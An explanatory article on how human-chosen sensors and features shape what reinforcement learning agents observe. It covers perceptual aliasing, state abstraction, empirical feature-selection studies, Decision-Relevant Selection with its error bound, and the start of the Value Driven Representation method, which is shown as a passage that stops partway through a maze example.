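# Human-chosen features and sensors in reinforcement learning, and how they are revised during training

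## What an agent can observe, and what a missing feature costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent may steer a robot, run a thermostat or pick the next exercise for a student. In most systems, a human designer chooses what the agent can observe by deciding which sensors to install (a camera, a contact switch, a log of answers) and which features to compute. A feature is any quantity derived from sensor readings or from the underlying situation. These choices determine the observation space, the set of inputs the agent can receive.

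Designers often choose what an agent will observe before anyone knows what a good strategy for the task is, so they can easily omit something that matters. Keramati and Brunskill (2019), in *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tutoring program whose designers must decide whether to log only students' answers or also use a webcam to detect frustration. If frustrated students need different treatment, a program that cannot tell who is frustrated will not learn to provide it, however long it trains. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to revise the observation space while the agent is still learning.

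### States, values and observations

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For Keramati and Brunskill's tutor, the state is what the student currently understands. A practice problem may move the student from not understanding one-digit addition to understanding it, and the tutor receives a large reward when the student passes a test.

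A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns from a given starting state:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s]

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. An optimal policy, π*, has the highest value in every state. An agent that knows Q*, the action values of π*, can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. The Q-learning algorithm estimates Q* from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state.

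That update relies on the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The property holds for states, but agents mostly receive observations. Keramati and Brunskill assume that each state produces one observation but that several states may produce the same one. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named this overlap perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. A policy that takes only the current observation as input gives each action the same probability in every state that produces that observation.

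An agent can safely confuse situations that require the same response. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* uses the term "perceptual aliasing" only for situations that look identical but require different responses. For example, a robot that sees only forwards should back up only if there is a battery charger behind it, which it cannot see.

### The price of one missing sensor

Suppose that a student has just answered a problem correctly. Half of the students at this point are calm and half are frustrated, and the tutoring program can either set a harder problem or offer encouragement. The rewards, invented for illustration, are these:

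| Action | Calm student | Frustrated student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problem | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Encouragement | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Without a frustration sensor, the program's best policy is to set the harder problem every time, which earns an average of 5. Choosing between the two actions at random averages between 4 and 5. With the sensor, the program can set the harder problem for calm students and encourage frustrated ones, which earns an average of (10 + 6)/2 = 8. The sensor therefore adds 3 per decision, which the designer can weigh against the webcam's cost and intrusiveness.

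The worth of observing a hidden condition depends on how common the condition is and how accurately it is detected. If one student in ten were frustrated, the blind policy would earn 9 and the informed policy 9.6, a gain of only 0.6. With the original mix of students, a detector that is right 80% of the time for both kinds of student brings the average to 6.6, so it is worth 1.6. At or below about 57% accuracy it is worth nothing, because the harder problem does at least as well even when the detector reads "frustrated".

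A feature can predict reward well without improving the program's decisions. Suppose every reward is 4 points higher in morning sessions, whichever action the program takes, and half the sessions are in the morning. A clock would greatly improve the program's forecast of its own reward, but calm students should still get the harder problem and frustrated students encouragement at any time of day. Average reward is 7 without the frustration sensor and 10 with it, and adding the clock changes neither figure. A designer who ranked candidate features by how well they predict reward could therefore rate the clock highly even though it doesn't improve the policy.

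In longer tasks, action values replace single rewards, and the losses can grow without limit. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with a problem of two states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and switches to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. The correct action differs between the states, and the agent cannot tell them apart. With R = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that always repeats one action receives at best 1 on the first step and −1 on every later step, for a total of −8. Choosing by coin toss at each step gives an average total of 0. These totals all scale with R, so the loss from confusing the two states does too.

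### Why Q-learning can fail even when a good policy is available

An agent may also fail to find the best policy its observations allow. Whitehead and Ballard showed this with a corridor of eight states, in which the agent earns a reward of 5,000 for reaching the right-hand end and should therefore always move right. They made the third and sixth states look identical. Moving right is correct in both, so the agent can still follow the optimal policy despite this aliasing. But when they started a Q-learning agent with that policy and let it adapt, the agent departed from the policy.

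The update rule causes the problem. The fifth state leads to the sixth, which produces the shared observation, so Q-learning scores the fifth at γ times that observation's value, always below that value. From the fourth state, the agent can step right to the fifth or left to the third, and it turns back because the third also produces the shared observation and so has the higher score. With γ = 0.9, the shared observation's value settles at about 3,540 under the always-right policy and the fifth state's at about 3,190, although the fifth state's true value is 4,050. Whitehead and Ballard report that the learner keeps oscillating among policies in such cases and never finds a stable one.

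Averaging the rewards that follow an observation until the end of an episode avoids this error because it never uses the next observation's score in place of the rewards still to come. Similarly, Keramati and Brunskill estimate the value of policies from recorded sequences of experience, without assuming that observations are Markov. Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, according to a proof by Littman cited in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. The paper also notes that some methods oriented towards total reward often perform very well.

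### How much of the state a policy needs

A state abstraction is a grouping of states that the agent treats as one, so a designer who chooses a many-to-one observation space has chosen an abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, classified abstractions by what the states in a group must have in common. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the five types along with what Q-learning achieves on each:

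| What states in one group share | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities between groups (model-irrelevance) | Reaches an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Reaches an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Reaches an optimal policy |
| An optimal action and its value | Yields an optimal policy, though the values may not converge unless behaviour during learning stays fixed |
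| An optimal action (π*-irrelevance) | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

π*-irrelevance demands the least. Each group needs one action that is optimal in all its states, and the states may otherwise differ in their rewards, their values and where they lead. In the tutoring example, mood and time of day make four combinations. Model-irrelevance keeps all four apart because their rewards differ, while π*-irrelevance needs only two groups, calm and frustrated. Ten more yes-or-no features like the clock would multiply the number of states by 1,024 and leave the number of groups at two.

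Grouping states by optimal action is appealing to anyone choosing inputs. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the resulting abstract problem as the smallest possible without losing the optimal policy. Keramati and Brunskill aim for this grouping with a method that starts from a coarse observation space and splits observations where a split seems likely to help. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) apply nearly the same test to features with a human-readable meaning. A feature matters if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. They also bound the loss from a grouping that is approximately right.

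A feature can be relevant during only part of a task. In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) studied a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Until the taxi picks up the passenger, the passenger's destination doesn't affect where the taxi should go.

The last row of the table is a real obstacle, though, as a small example from Jong and Stone shows. An agent makes two choices, and the first can either earn 0 and lead to a state where the final reward is 3, or earn 1 and lead to a state where the final reward is at most 1. The same action is optimal in both later states, so π*-irrelevance permits merging them. Once they are merged, both first choices appear to lead to the same state, so the one that earns 1 immediately looks better. The agent ends up with 2 instead of 3 because it needed to tell the two states apart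 to learn the first choice, even though it didn't need to for the final one.

Jong and Stone's remedy is to ignore the irrelevant variable only inside certain multi-step actions, while the part of the agent that selects among those actions still receives every variable. This works if the full state is available, but not if the designer never installed the sensor. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may still succeed where Q-learning fails. A designer who wants the smallest sufficient set of inputs therefore has to choose the learning method as carefully as the inputs.

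### Inputs to the policy and features of the reward

Features also determine the reward, and these can differ from the features the policy uses to choose actions. In Whitehead and Ballard's model, reward depends on the state of the world, while the policy depends on the agent's internal representation of it. A tutoring program may be rewarded based on a final exam that it never sees when it chooses a problem. In the earlier example, the time of day affects the reward but is of no use to the policy.

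Suppose the designer decides that setting a harder problem for a frustrated student does harm, and changes the reward for doing so from 0 to −4. The program still has no sensor for frustration, so it must treat calm and frustrated students the same way. Setting everyone a harder problem now earns an average of 3, while encouraging everyone earns 4, so the program switches to encouragement. With the sensor it would still earn an average of 8. The change in reward therefore raises the sensor's value from 3 to 4.

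The two kinds of omission are also detected differently. When a policy lacks an input it needs, the agent earns less reward, and careful analysis of its experience may reveal the problem. When the reward function omits something people value, the agent can score perfectly while doing the wrong thing. Its expected return is calculated from the same incomplete reward function, so someone has to notice the behavior and object to it.

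### When memory can replace a sensor

An agent that cannot observe the state may still be able to infer it from what happened earlier. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can keep a probability distribution over the possible states, called a belief state, and update it after each observation. Simpler substitutes are common, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) mentions two: stacking recent observations, or using a recurrent neural network, whose internal state summarises the past.

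Memory helps when the past carries information about what is hidden now. Suppose a student's mood lasts for a session of ten problems and clearly affects the first result. The program can set a harder problem first, for an average of 5, and infer the mood from the result. It then averages 8 on each of the other nine problems, for a session total of 77, compared with 80 with a webcam and 50 with neither webcam nor memory. If the mood instead changes at random before every problem, with even odds each time, earlier results carry no information about the current mood, and even a program with perfect memory averages only 50 per session. In Singh and colleagues' two-state problem, remembering the last action is enough. An agent that alternates its actions loses at most the first step, so it gets a total of at least 8 out of a possible 10.

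*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the game Battleship in which the agent observes only whether its last shot hit. With memory, the agent can recover one kind of hidden information, the full grid of past hits and misses, but not the other, the positions of the ships. An agent that sees the ships therefore sets an upper bound on performance that an agent relying on memory often cannot reach.

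Hidden information does not always matter to the task. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from popular multi-agent benchmarks, where each agent sees only part of the situation. Only 43% of the scenarios needed memory for high returns. This result depends on the two standard algorithms they trained, and a better learner might benefit more from memory, but it suggests that hidden information alone is not a good enough reason to add a sensor.

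Comparing agents with more and less information can measure what a sensor would add, and Tao and colleagues use such gaps in returns to select their benchmark tasks. But unless the agents are alike in everything except the sensor, the comparison can make a useful sensor look worthless or even harmful. In simulated control tasks where Tao and colleagues hid either positions or velocities, recurrent agents with these partial observations more often than not outperformed memoryless agents that received the full state, because the network architecture mattered more than the missing inputs.

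## Choosing features from a known list

The simplest way to choose among a known list of candidate inputs is to train agents on different sets and compare the results. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2025) describes this approach for a simulated spacecraft that flies around another one and inspects 99 points on its surface. A point counts only if the Sun is lighting it. Every agent received its own position and velocity. The candidate inputs were the number of points inspected, the angle of the Sun, and a pointer towards the nearest cluster of uninspected points.

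Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds on each of the eight possible combinations. The table shows the finished agents' average performance after dropping the top and bottom quarters of results. Fuel use is the total change in velocity the thrusters produced.

| Added sensors | Success rate | Points inspected | Fuel use (m/s) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 98.7 | 13.6 | 8.00 |
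| Count | 0.04 | 90.1 | 56.3 | 3.26 |
| Sun angle | 0.16 | 90.9 | 8.2 | 7.55 |
| Pointer | 0.58 | 96.3 | 9.5 | 8.21 |
| Count and Sun angle | 0.00 | 85.8 | 52.8 | 3.22 |
| Count and pointer | 0.28 | 92.4 | 4.8 | 8.70 |
| Sun angle and pointer | 0.71 | 98.3 | 3.2 | 9.32 |
| All three | 0.48 | 96.8 | 5.2 | 8.98 |

The count made complete inspections rarer in every combination. On its own, it cut the success rate from 0.83 to 0.04 and quadrupled fuel use. When added to the pointer, it halved fuel use, which raised the reward, but it also halved the success rate.

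Testing candidates one at a time can lead a designer to reject a sensor that is useful in combination, such as the Sun angle. An agent with only the Sun angle added did worse than an agent with no added sensors. But in the best pair, which combined it with the pointer, the Sun angle cut fuel use by two-thirds and raised the success rate from 0.58 to 0.71.

The best set also depends on the measure. The agents with no added sensors completed the inspection most often, but they used about four times as much fuel as those with the Sun angle and pointer. In the final evaluation, each inspected point added 0.1 to the score and each metre per second of fuel subtracted 0.1, so the extra fuel lowered the score by about as much as missing ten points. Someone who needed every point inspected and had fuel to spare would prefer no added sensors.

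The same study trained agents on three more observation spaces that kept the Sun angle and pointer but changed the frame of reference, bringing the total to 110 agents. Total reward stayed between 9.28 and 9.38. The network could apparently learn the change of coordinates, at least in a task where the spacecraft doesn't have to control its rotation.

Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, ran a similar benchmark on four simulated machines: a double pendulum on a cart, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". They trained ten agents for each observation space. On the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, agents with only raw sensor readings (joint angles and velocities, plus orientation and acceleration) learned most slowly on average. Adding the robot's height and linear velocity helped considerably. Flags for whether a foot was touching the ground made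 little difference, although engineers of conventional walking controllers consider them crucial. The choice between two coordinate systems hardly mattered.

One addition did clear harm. When Kim and Ha gave the hopper its horizontal position along the track, learning slowed sharply.

### Why an extra input can do harm

An agent can always ignore an input, so adding one never lowers the value of the best policy available to it. But an extra input can make a good policy harder to learn from limited experience.

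Part of the problem is that useless features divide the agent's experience into smaller samples. Suppose two actions differ by 1 in average reward, individual rewards have a standard deviation of 5, and the agent has tried each action 100 times. The worse action will look better about 8% of the time. If the agent keeps separate records for the two values of a useless yes-or-no feature, each record has 50 trials of each action, and the risk rises to 16%. With three useless features, each record has 12 or 13 trials of each action, and the risk is about 31%. A neural network reduces the effect by sharing experience between similar inputs, but it still has to learn which inputs to ignore.

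An input can also lead the agent to learn a poor policy. Kim and Ha suspect that an input is harmful only if it is deceptive enough to dominate early learning but irrelevant over longer horizons. The spacecraft's count sensor fits that description. Hamilton and colleagues found that all three sensors generally sped up learning during the first million steps, but that by two million the count was preventing further progress in some sensor combinations. The count and the hopper's horizontal position both tend to increase as the agent does well, so an agent could easily learn to rely on them by mistake when choosing actions.

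That resemblance isn't a rule, however. Kim and Ha also gave the hopper random numbers, a clock, a frame counter and a running total of foot contacts. None of the four had a noticeable effect, although the last three also climb. Nobody could have told from the list beforehand that horizontal position was the one to leave out.

Designers often compress information to limit these problems. The spacecraft's designers could have supplied 99 separate flags, one per surface point, but that would have required a much larger network and tied the agent to one pattern of points. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that applies forces to a mechanical or electrical system so that its motion covers as wide a range of states as possible, which gives engineers better data for modelling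 it. The agent needs to know which states the system has already visited, so a separately trained network compresses that record from a grid of 900 cells into eight numbers.

Witmeur and colleagues write that no standard set of inputs exists for the task, so they chose the rest of the agent's inputs by training agents on several candidate sets and comparing the returns. They kept the current state, the previous state, the previous action and the compressed record. The paper gives no scores for the rejected sets, so a reader can't tell how much the choice mattered. Testing each set was quick, since one training run takes about 15 minutes on a laptop.

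### Comparing features on recorded data

Trial and error takes far longer when the experience comes from people. In *Comparing the Utility of State Features in Spoken Dialogue Using Reinforcement Learning*, Tetreault and Litman (2006) studied what a spoken physics tutor should track about its students. Running new students through each version could have taken months, so they used 100 recorded dialogues, five from each of 20 students.

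Tetreault and Litman first estimated an MDP from the recorded tutoring dialogues. The tutor's actions were to ask a simple question, a complex question, a mixture of both, or no question. Dialogues with the ten students who learned most ended in a reward of 100, and the others in a reward of −100. The baseline state recorded whether the last answer was correct and whether the student sounded certain, uncertain or neutral, which makes six states. They then added one two-valued feature at a time to this baseline, solved the resulting twelve-state problem, and counted the states in which the best action had changed. They had introduced this method earlier the same year, in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Build a Better Model of Dialogue State*, to study when a tutor should give feedback.

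They reasoned that a feature matters if it changes what the tutor should do, which is close to the idea behind π*-irrelevance. Knowing whether the tutor was repeating a concept changed the action in 10 of the 12 states. Knowing whether the student was frustrated changed it in 8, and knowing whether the student had answered at least half of the questions correctly so far changed it in 4.

As a control, Tetreault and Litman added a feature with random values. It changed the action in 5.1 states on average across 40 attempts, or over 40% of the policy, which shows how much diluting a small dataset can alter a policy. The share of correct answers changed the action in fewer states than this random feature did, so they judged it fairly useless. They had checked that their estimates settled down as they added students, but settled estimates can evidently still reflect a good deal of chance.

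The frustration feature beat the control, but some of its changes depend on very few cases. For example, only 14 of the recorded turns came from students who were correct, uncertain and frustrated. Human annotators also labeled frustration and certainty. An automatic detector identified certainty with only 60% accuracy on the same recordings, so a live tutor would have had much less accurate information than was used in the comparison.

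A changed action is also not necessarily a better one. Tetreault and Litman estimated the reward under each policy, and repeated concepts again came first, but they used the same dialogues that had produced the policies and did not test any policy on new students. Researchers continued to study what a tutor should track, including in *Evaluating State Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Turn-Taking Policies in Tutorial Dialogue* (Mitchell, Boyer and Lester, 2013).

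### Searching by adding and deleting inputs

Kim and Ha used what they learned from their benchmark to automate the trial and error. Their search grows a set of inputs and prunes it along the way:

1. Train an agent on the raw sensors and record its average reward over the whole training run.
2. Add a randomly chosen group of related channels, such as contact flags or the positions of all body parts, and train a new agent.
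3. Keep the group only if the score improves.
4. After keeping a group, test every channel in the enlarged set and delete those that appear useless or harmful.
5. Return to step 2 with another group.

Each agent in the search trains for 200,000 steps, or 30,000 for the pendulum. When Kim and Ha cut training below 100,000 steps on the hopper, the search chose noticeably worse inputs.

Step 4 uses the Dropout-Permutation Test. They train another agent with dropout, which randomly blanks out some of its inputs. They then run the trained agent repeatedly, each time replacing one channel's values with random ones from its usual range. If performance drops sharply, the agent needed the channel. If performance stays the same or improves, the channel is a candidate for deletion.

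The blanking is essential, as the hopper's harmful horizontal position shows. Kim and Ha trained agents with different dropout rates and then scrambled this one channel:

| Share of inputs blanked in training | Score with all channels intact | Score with horizontal position scrambled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 688 | 1,010 | +47% |
| 10% | 1,051 | 1,451 | +38% |
| 5% | 1,138 | 1,316 | +16% |
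| 1% | 2,685 | 983 | −63% |

With 10% dropout, the agent does better when the channel carries only noise, so the test correctly marks the channel for deletion. With 1% dropout, the same channel looks essential. Scrambling a channel shows how much the trained agent relies on it, and an agent that has learned to rely on a misleading input will do worse without it. Dropout discourages the agent from depending on any single channel, so the test better indicates whether a channel is worth keeping.

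Kim and Ha settled on 10%, where the agent scores 1,051, well under half of its score with 1%. They are therefore using a much weaker hopper to judge how important each input is to a skilled one.

Another risk is that two channels may carry the same reading. An agent trained with dropout can use either one, so scrambling them one at a time may make both look unnecessary. The published algorithm deletes every channel below the threshold at once and doesn't retrain on the reduced set before recording its score, so a bad deletion could go unnoticed until a later round.

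The search still found inputs that generally let agents learn at least as fast as they did with the raw sensors or the standard inputs of OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test tasks. The exception was the half-cheetah. Kim and Ha think it does better with few inputs because it depends less on balance, while their search tends to add more.

Repeated searches didn't always choose the same features. Over ten runs, the search chose linear velocity nine times for the hopper, ten for the walker and seven for the half-cheetah. It chose contact flags in zero, three and two runs respectively, which fits the benchmark. But it chose the positions of the body parts in four, seven and four runs, so a designer could easily get a different result by running the search again.

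### Selecting features by the decisions they affect

In April 2026, Raman and colleagues proposed Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), which avoids training a new agent for every candidate set of features. DRS chooses among human-readable features called concepts. Each concept, such as "the door is open", is true or false in a given state. The designer supplies a list of K concepts and limits the agent to at most k of them, because a policy that uses fewer concepts is easier to understand.

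The method starts from an agent that someone has already trained without this restriction. That agent's action values show how much it matters if two states become indistinguishable. Raman and colleagues define the Q-distance between states s and s′ as the largest difference in value that any single action has between them:

D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

A set of concepts merges states that have the same value for every concept in the set. The abstraction error, ε, is the largest Q-distance between two merged states. If ε is zero, merged states have identical action values, and the agent loses nothing by treating them as the same state.

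DRS finds its set by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some or all of the unknowns must be whole numbers. One unknown per concept, x, is 1 if the program selects that concept. One unknown per pair of states, Y, is 1 if the program counts the pair as separated. The program minimises the total Q-distance of the pairs it leaves together:

minimise Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′))

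The program may select at most k concepts, and it may count a pair of states as separated only if at least one selected concept differs between them. The full version adds two conditions. The program may count a pair as separated only if it also counts every pair with a greater Q-distance as separated, and it must separate at least a fraction ρ of the pairs that require different actions.

In the tutoring example, mood and time of day make four situations, and mornings add 4 points to every reward. We treat each decision on its own. The designer offers two concepts, "the student is frustrated" and "it is morning", but allows only one to be chosen. Choosing frustration merges the two pairs of situations that differ only in time of day, each with a Q-distance of 4, for a total of 8. Choosing morning merges calm students with frustrated ones, and those two pairs have a Q-distance of 10 each,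 for a total of 20. The program correctly picks frustration because its total is lower.

If the morning bonus is raised to 12, frustration leaves a total of 24 and the clock still leaves 20, so the useless clock does better on the program's objective. The fraction ρ prevents this mistake by setting the share of pairs of situations calling for different actions that the program must separate. There are four such pairs, and the clock separates only two. Raman and colleagues set ρ to 0.75, which requires at least three, and only frustration separates that many.

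Raman and colleagues prove that, with the ordering rule and with ρ set to zero, the program finds the smallest ε that any k concepts from the list can achieve. They dropped the rule in their experiments because it was too strict, and restoring it lowered performance in one of the two tasks where they tried it. The version they tested therefore minimises a total rather than the largest error, and the proof doesn't cover it.

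### What the error bound can tell a designer

For any set of concepts with abstraction error ε, Raman and colleagues bound the value an agent can lose by using those concepts in place of the full state:

V^π*(s) − V^πc(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

Here πc is the best policy that uses only the chosen concepts. The result comes from earlier work by Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman on states with approximately equal action values. The paper's own small example, with the discount factor γ set to 0.9, shows what the result means in practice.

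Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a ring. In each state the agent can stay, move left or move right. Each action earns 1 in state 1 or 3 and nothing in state 2 or 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to stay in 1 or 3, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and to move to a neighbour from 2 or 4, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal value averaged over the four starting states is 9.5.

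Suppose the agent may use one concept. The first candidate is whether the state's number is even. This merges state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4, and the states in each pair have identical action values. So ε is 0, the bound is 0, and the agent still averages 9.5.

The second candidate is whether the number is divisible by 3, which separates state 3 and merges the rest. The agent now needs a single rule for states 1, 2 and 4. Its best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3 and then stay there. If it moves right, the values are:

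| Starting state | Optimal value | Value with the second concept | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 | 0.81 |

The average is 9.07, and the largest loss is 0.9. The largest difference between merged states is ε = 1.9, which comes from staying in states 1 and 2. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 but 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in state 2. The bound is 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380. No policy in this problem can be worth more than 10, so a guarantee that the agent loses at most 380 is uninformative.

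The bound is also loose in problems other than the ring. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. This threshold is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99, where action values can reach 100. Raman and colleagues say that a tighter bound is difficult to obtain and that the (1 − γ)² term is standard for this kind of abstraction.

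When ε is zero or very close to it, the bound guarantees that the chosen concepts are good enough. Smaller errors are also preferable because the worst possible loss shrinks in proportion to ε. However, a designer can't use the bound to predict the actual loss or to decide whether one more concept is worth adding.

Comparing two sets by their ε is also risky, because Q-distance penalises any difference in value between merged states, even if it doesn't affect which action is best. In the tutoring example with the morning bonus of 12, the frustration concept has an ε of 12 and loses nothing, while the clock has an ε of 10 and loses 3 points per decision.

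### When the concepts themselves are unreliable

An agent that works from camera images has to predict whether each concept is true, and it will sometimes be wrong. Two states that differ on a concept may then look the same to the agent.

Raman and colleagues handle this with a variant called DRS-log. Suppose a predictor is right with probability δ, and its errors are independent. Two states that truly differ on the concept get the same prediction when exactly one of the two predictions is wrong, which happens with probability 2δ(1 − δ). That is 9.5% for a predictor with 95% accuracy and 25.5% for one with 85%. If two concepts both distinguish the states, the agent confuses the states only if both concepts fail. With two 85% predictors, the probability is 0.255 × 0.255, or about 6.5%. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which an optimisation program can handle more easily. DRS-log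 can therefore select a second concept that distinguishes the same states as the first, even though this uses up part of its limit.

The formula overrates bad predictors. A coin toss carries no information, but the formula counts it as half a separation because it makes two states look different half the time. The assumption of independent errors also matters, because Raman and colleagues show that if errors can fall on the worst possible states, no choice of concepts can guarantee a low abstraction error, however accurate the predictors are on average.

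### How well the selected concepts work

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), fetching a key to open a door in a small grid world (MiniGrid), the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and choosing insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. They let each method select a quarter of the candidate concepts, for example 3 of 12 in CartPole and 57 of 228 in Pong. They then trained a new agent on the selected concepts and repeated this six times.

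They compared DRS with three simpler methods. One chose concepts at random, another chose those that varied most between true and false, and a greedy method chose those that best accounted for differences in action values, which is close to ranking features by how well they predict reward. When agents received the true value of every concept, those using DRS earned 159% more reward than those using the best alternative in CartPole, 44% more in the insulin task, 28% more in MiniGrid and 5% more in Boxing.

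The concepts each method chose in MiniGrid suggest why. DRS consistently chose concepts about the direction the agent was facing, on average three of the four available, while the greedy and high-variance methods chose none. The agent needs this information to decide whether to turn or walk forwards.

In Pong, DRS did poorly when the agents received true concept values, but both DRS and DRS-log were among the best methods when a neural network predicted the concepts from images. Raman and colleagues say that the selected concepts can better use uncertainty, which describes the reversal more than it explains it. With imperfect predictors, the two methods also led in MiniGrid and Boxing, and they beat the alternatives by at least 58% in CartPole.

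The number of concepts the designer allows can matter as much as which ones the method picks. On a scale from 0 to 100, CartPole agents with two concepts never scored above 38. Agents with three concepts reached 77 when the predictors were 95% accurate, but never scored above 43 when they were 85% accurate. DRS doesn't choose the number of concepts, so the designer has to find a workable one by trial.

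Raman and colleagues also compared automatic selection with human choices, using a collection of bird photographs labelled with 312 concepts. Most earlier studies had used 112 of these, selected by hand. DRS picked the same 112 when allowed that many, and with only 80 it came within 0.6% of the full manual set's performance. This is limited evidence for DRS, because naming a bird is a single classification with no later consequences, not a reinforcement learning task, and because picking the most variable concepts also reproduced the manual list.

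DRS is quick once the action values are available. Pong's 228 concepts could form 2²²⁸ combinations, but only 1,951 appeared in 200,000 steps of play, and all the selection methods finished in under ten minutes. The starting agent doesn't need to be perfect. In MiniGrid, DRS still selected good concepts when that agent had trained for only 100,000 steps. If the estimated action values are off by at most δ, the full version of the program selects a set whose ε is at most 4δ above the best achievable.

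DRS requires an agent already trained on a richer observation space than the one the designer is choosing, which limits its uses. It suits someone who wants to turn an opaque policy into one that people can read, and whose mistaken concepts they can correct while it runs. It also suits a designer who can simulate every candidate sensor before buying any. It helps little when the agent has never had the relevant sensor, because no action values then reflect what the sensor would reveal.

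The method is also limited by the list of candidate concepts. Before solving the program, Raman and colleagues merge all states that have the same value for every concept on the list. If calm and frustrated students have the same value for every concept, the program treats them as one state, and its output will not show that they needed different treatment.

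## Detecting a missing distinction and estimating its worth

A hidden distinction can show up in an agent's record of its own experience, even if the agent has never had a frustration sensor. Suppose the harder problem sometimes goes very well and sometimes very badly after the same observation, and students who did badly once usually do badly again. The observation then probably covers two kinds of student who need different treatment.

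Keramati and Brunskill built their splitting method, Value Driven Representation (VDR), on this idea. It searches the agent's records for observations worth splitting in two. If a split promises a better policy, VDR prompts the designer for a feature or sensor that could tell the two halves apart. One round has five steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current observation space, using every episode recorded so far.
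2. Follow that policy for one episode and add the result to the records.
3. For each observation in turn, suppose that it covers two hidden conditions, and label every past occurrence with one of them.
4. Find the best policy for the relabelled records and estimate its value.
5. Score each candidate split. If the highest score reaches a threshold, propose that split to the designer.

### Valuing a policy from old records

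Both policy searches depend on off-policy evaluation, because they must value policies the agent has never followed. Aliasing makes this harder. A common shortcut is to fit an MDP to the records as if each observation were a state. In Singh and colleagues' two-state problem, an agent that acts at random earns +1 and −1 equally often from each action, so the fitted model gives every policy a value of 0, even though repeating one action earns −1 at almost every step.

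Importance sampling avoids this error by working with whole histories. It uses the recorded episodes in which the agent acted as the new policy would have, and weights each by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the estimate is right on average whatever the observations leave out.

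In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used importance sampling to compare ways of representing the players of Refraction, an online game about fractions. They then deployed the best policies to 2,000 students. The adaptive policy improved the study's measure of achievement by 32% over random and expert-designed sequences.

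Refraction suited the method because the program made only six choices per player. If the recorded agent chose between two actions at random, one episode in 64 matches a given fixed policy on all six choices. With 20 choices, about one episode in a million matches, so the estimate depends on the few episodes that happen to match. VDR uses a different estimator, which fills in the rest of an episode when the records run out.

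### The trajectory tree

The estimator, Off-Policy Tree Evaluation, stores the agent's records as a tree. Episodes share a path until their observations or actions first differ. Each node holds counts of the actions the agent tried from that point and of what followed.

Keramati and Brunskill illustrate the tree with a maze from Andrew McCallum's 1995 doctoral thesis. It has three states, s1, s2 and s3. In each one the agent faces a wall at a T-junction and turns right or left, and all three junctions look the same. The agent has completed two episodes of three steps:

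| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1, right, reward 0.7 | s3, left, reward −0.7 | s2, right, reward 1.0 |
| 2 | s1, right, reward 0.7 | s3, right, reward −0.5 | s1, right, reward 0.7 |

The caption of the paper's maze diagram gives s3 as the start, but both episodes in the paper's table begin in s1. The agent receives the same observation at every step, so the episodes share a path in the tree through the first right turn and then split.

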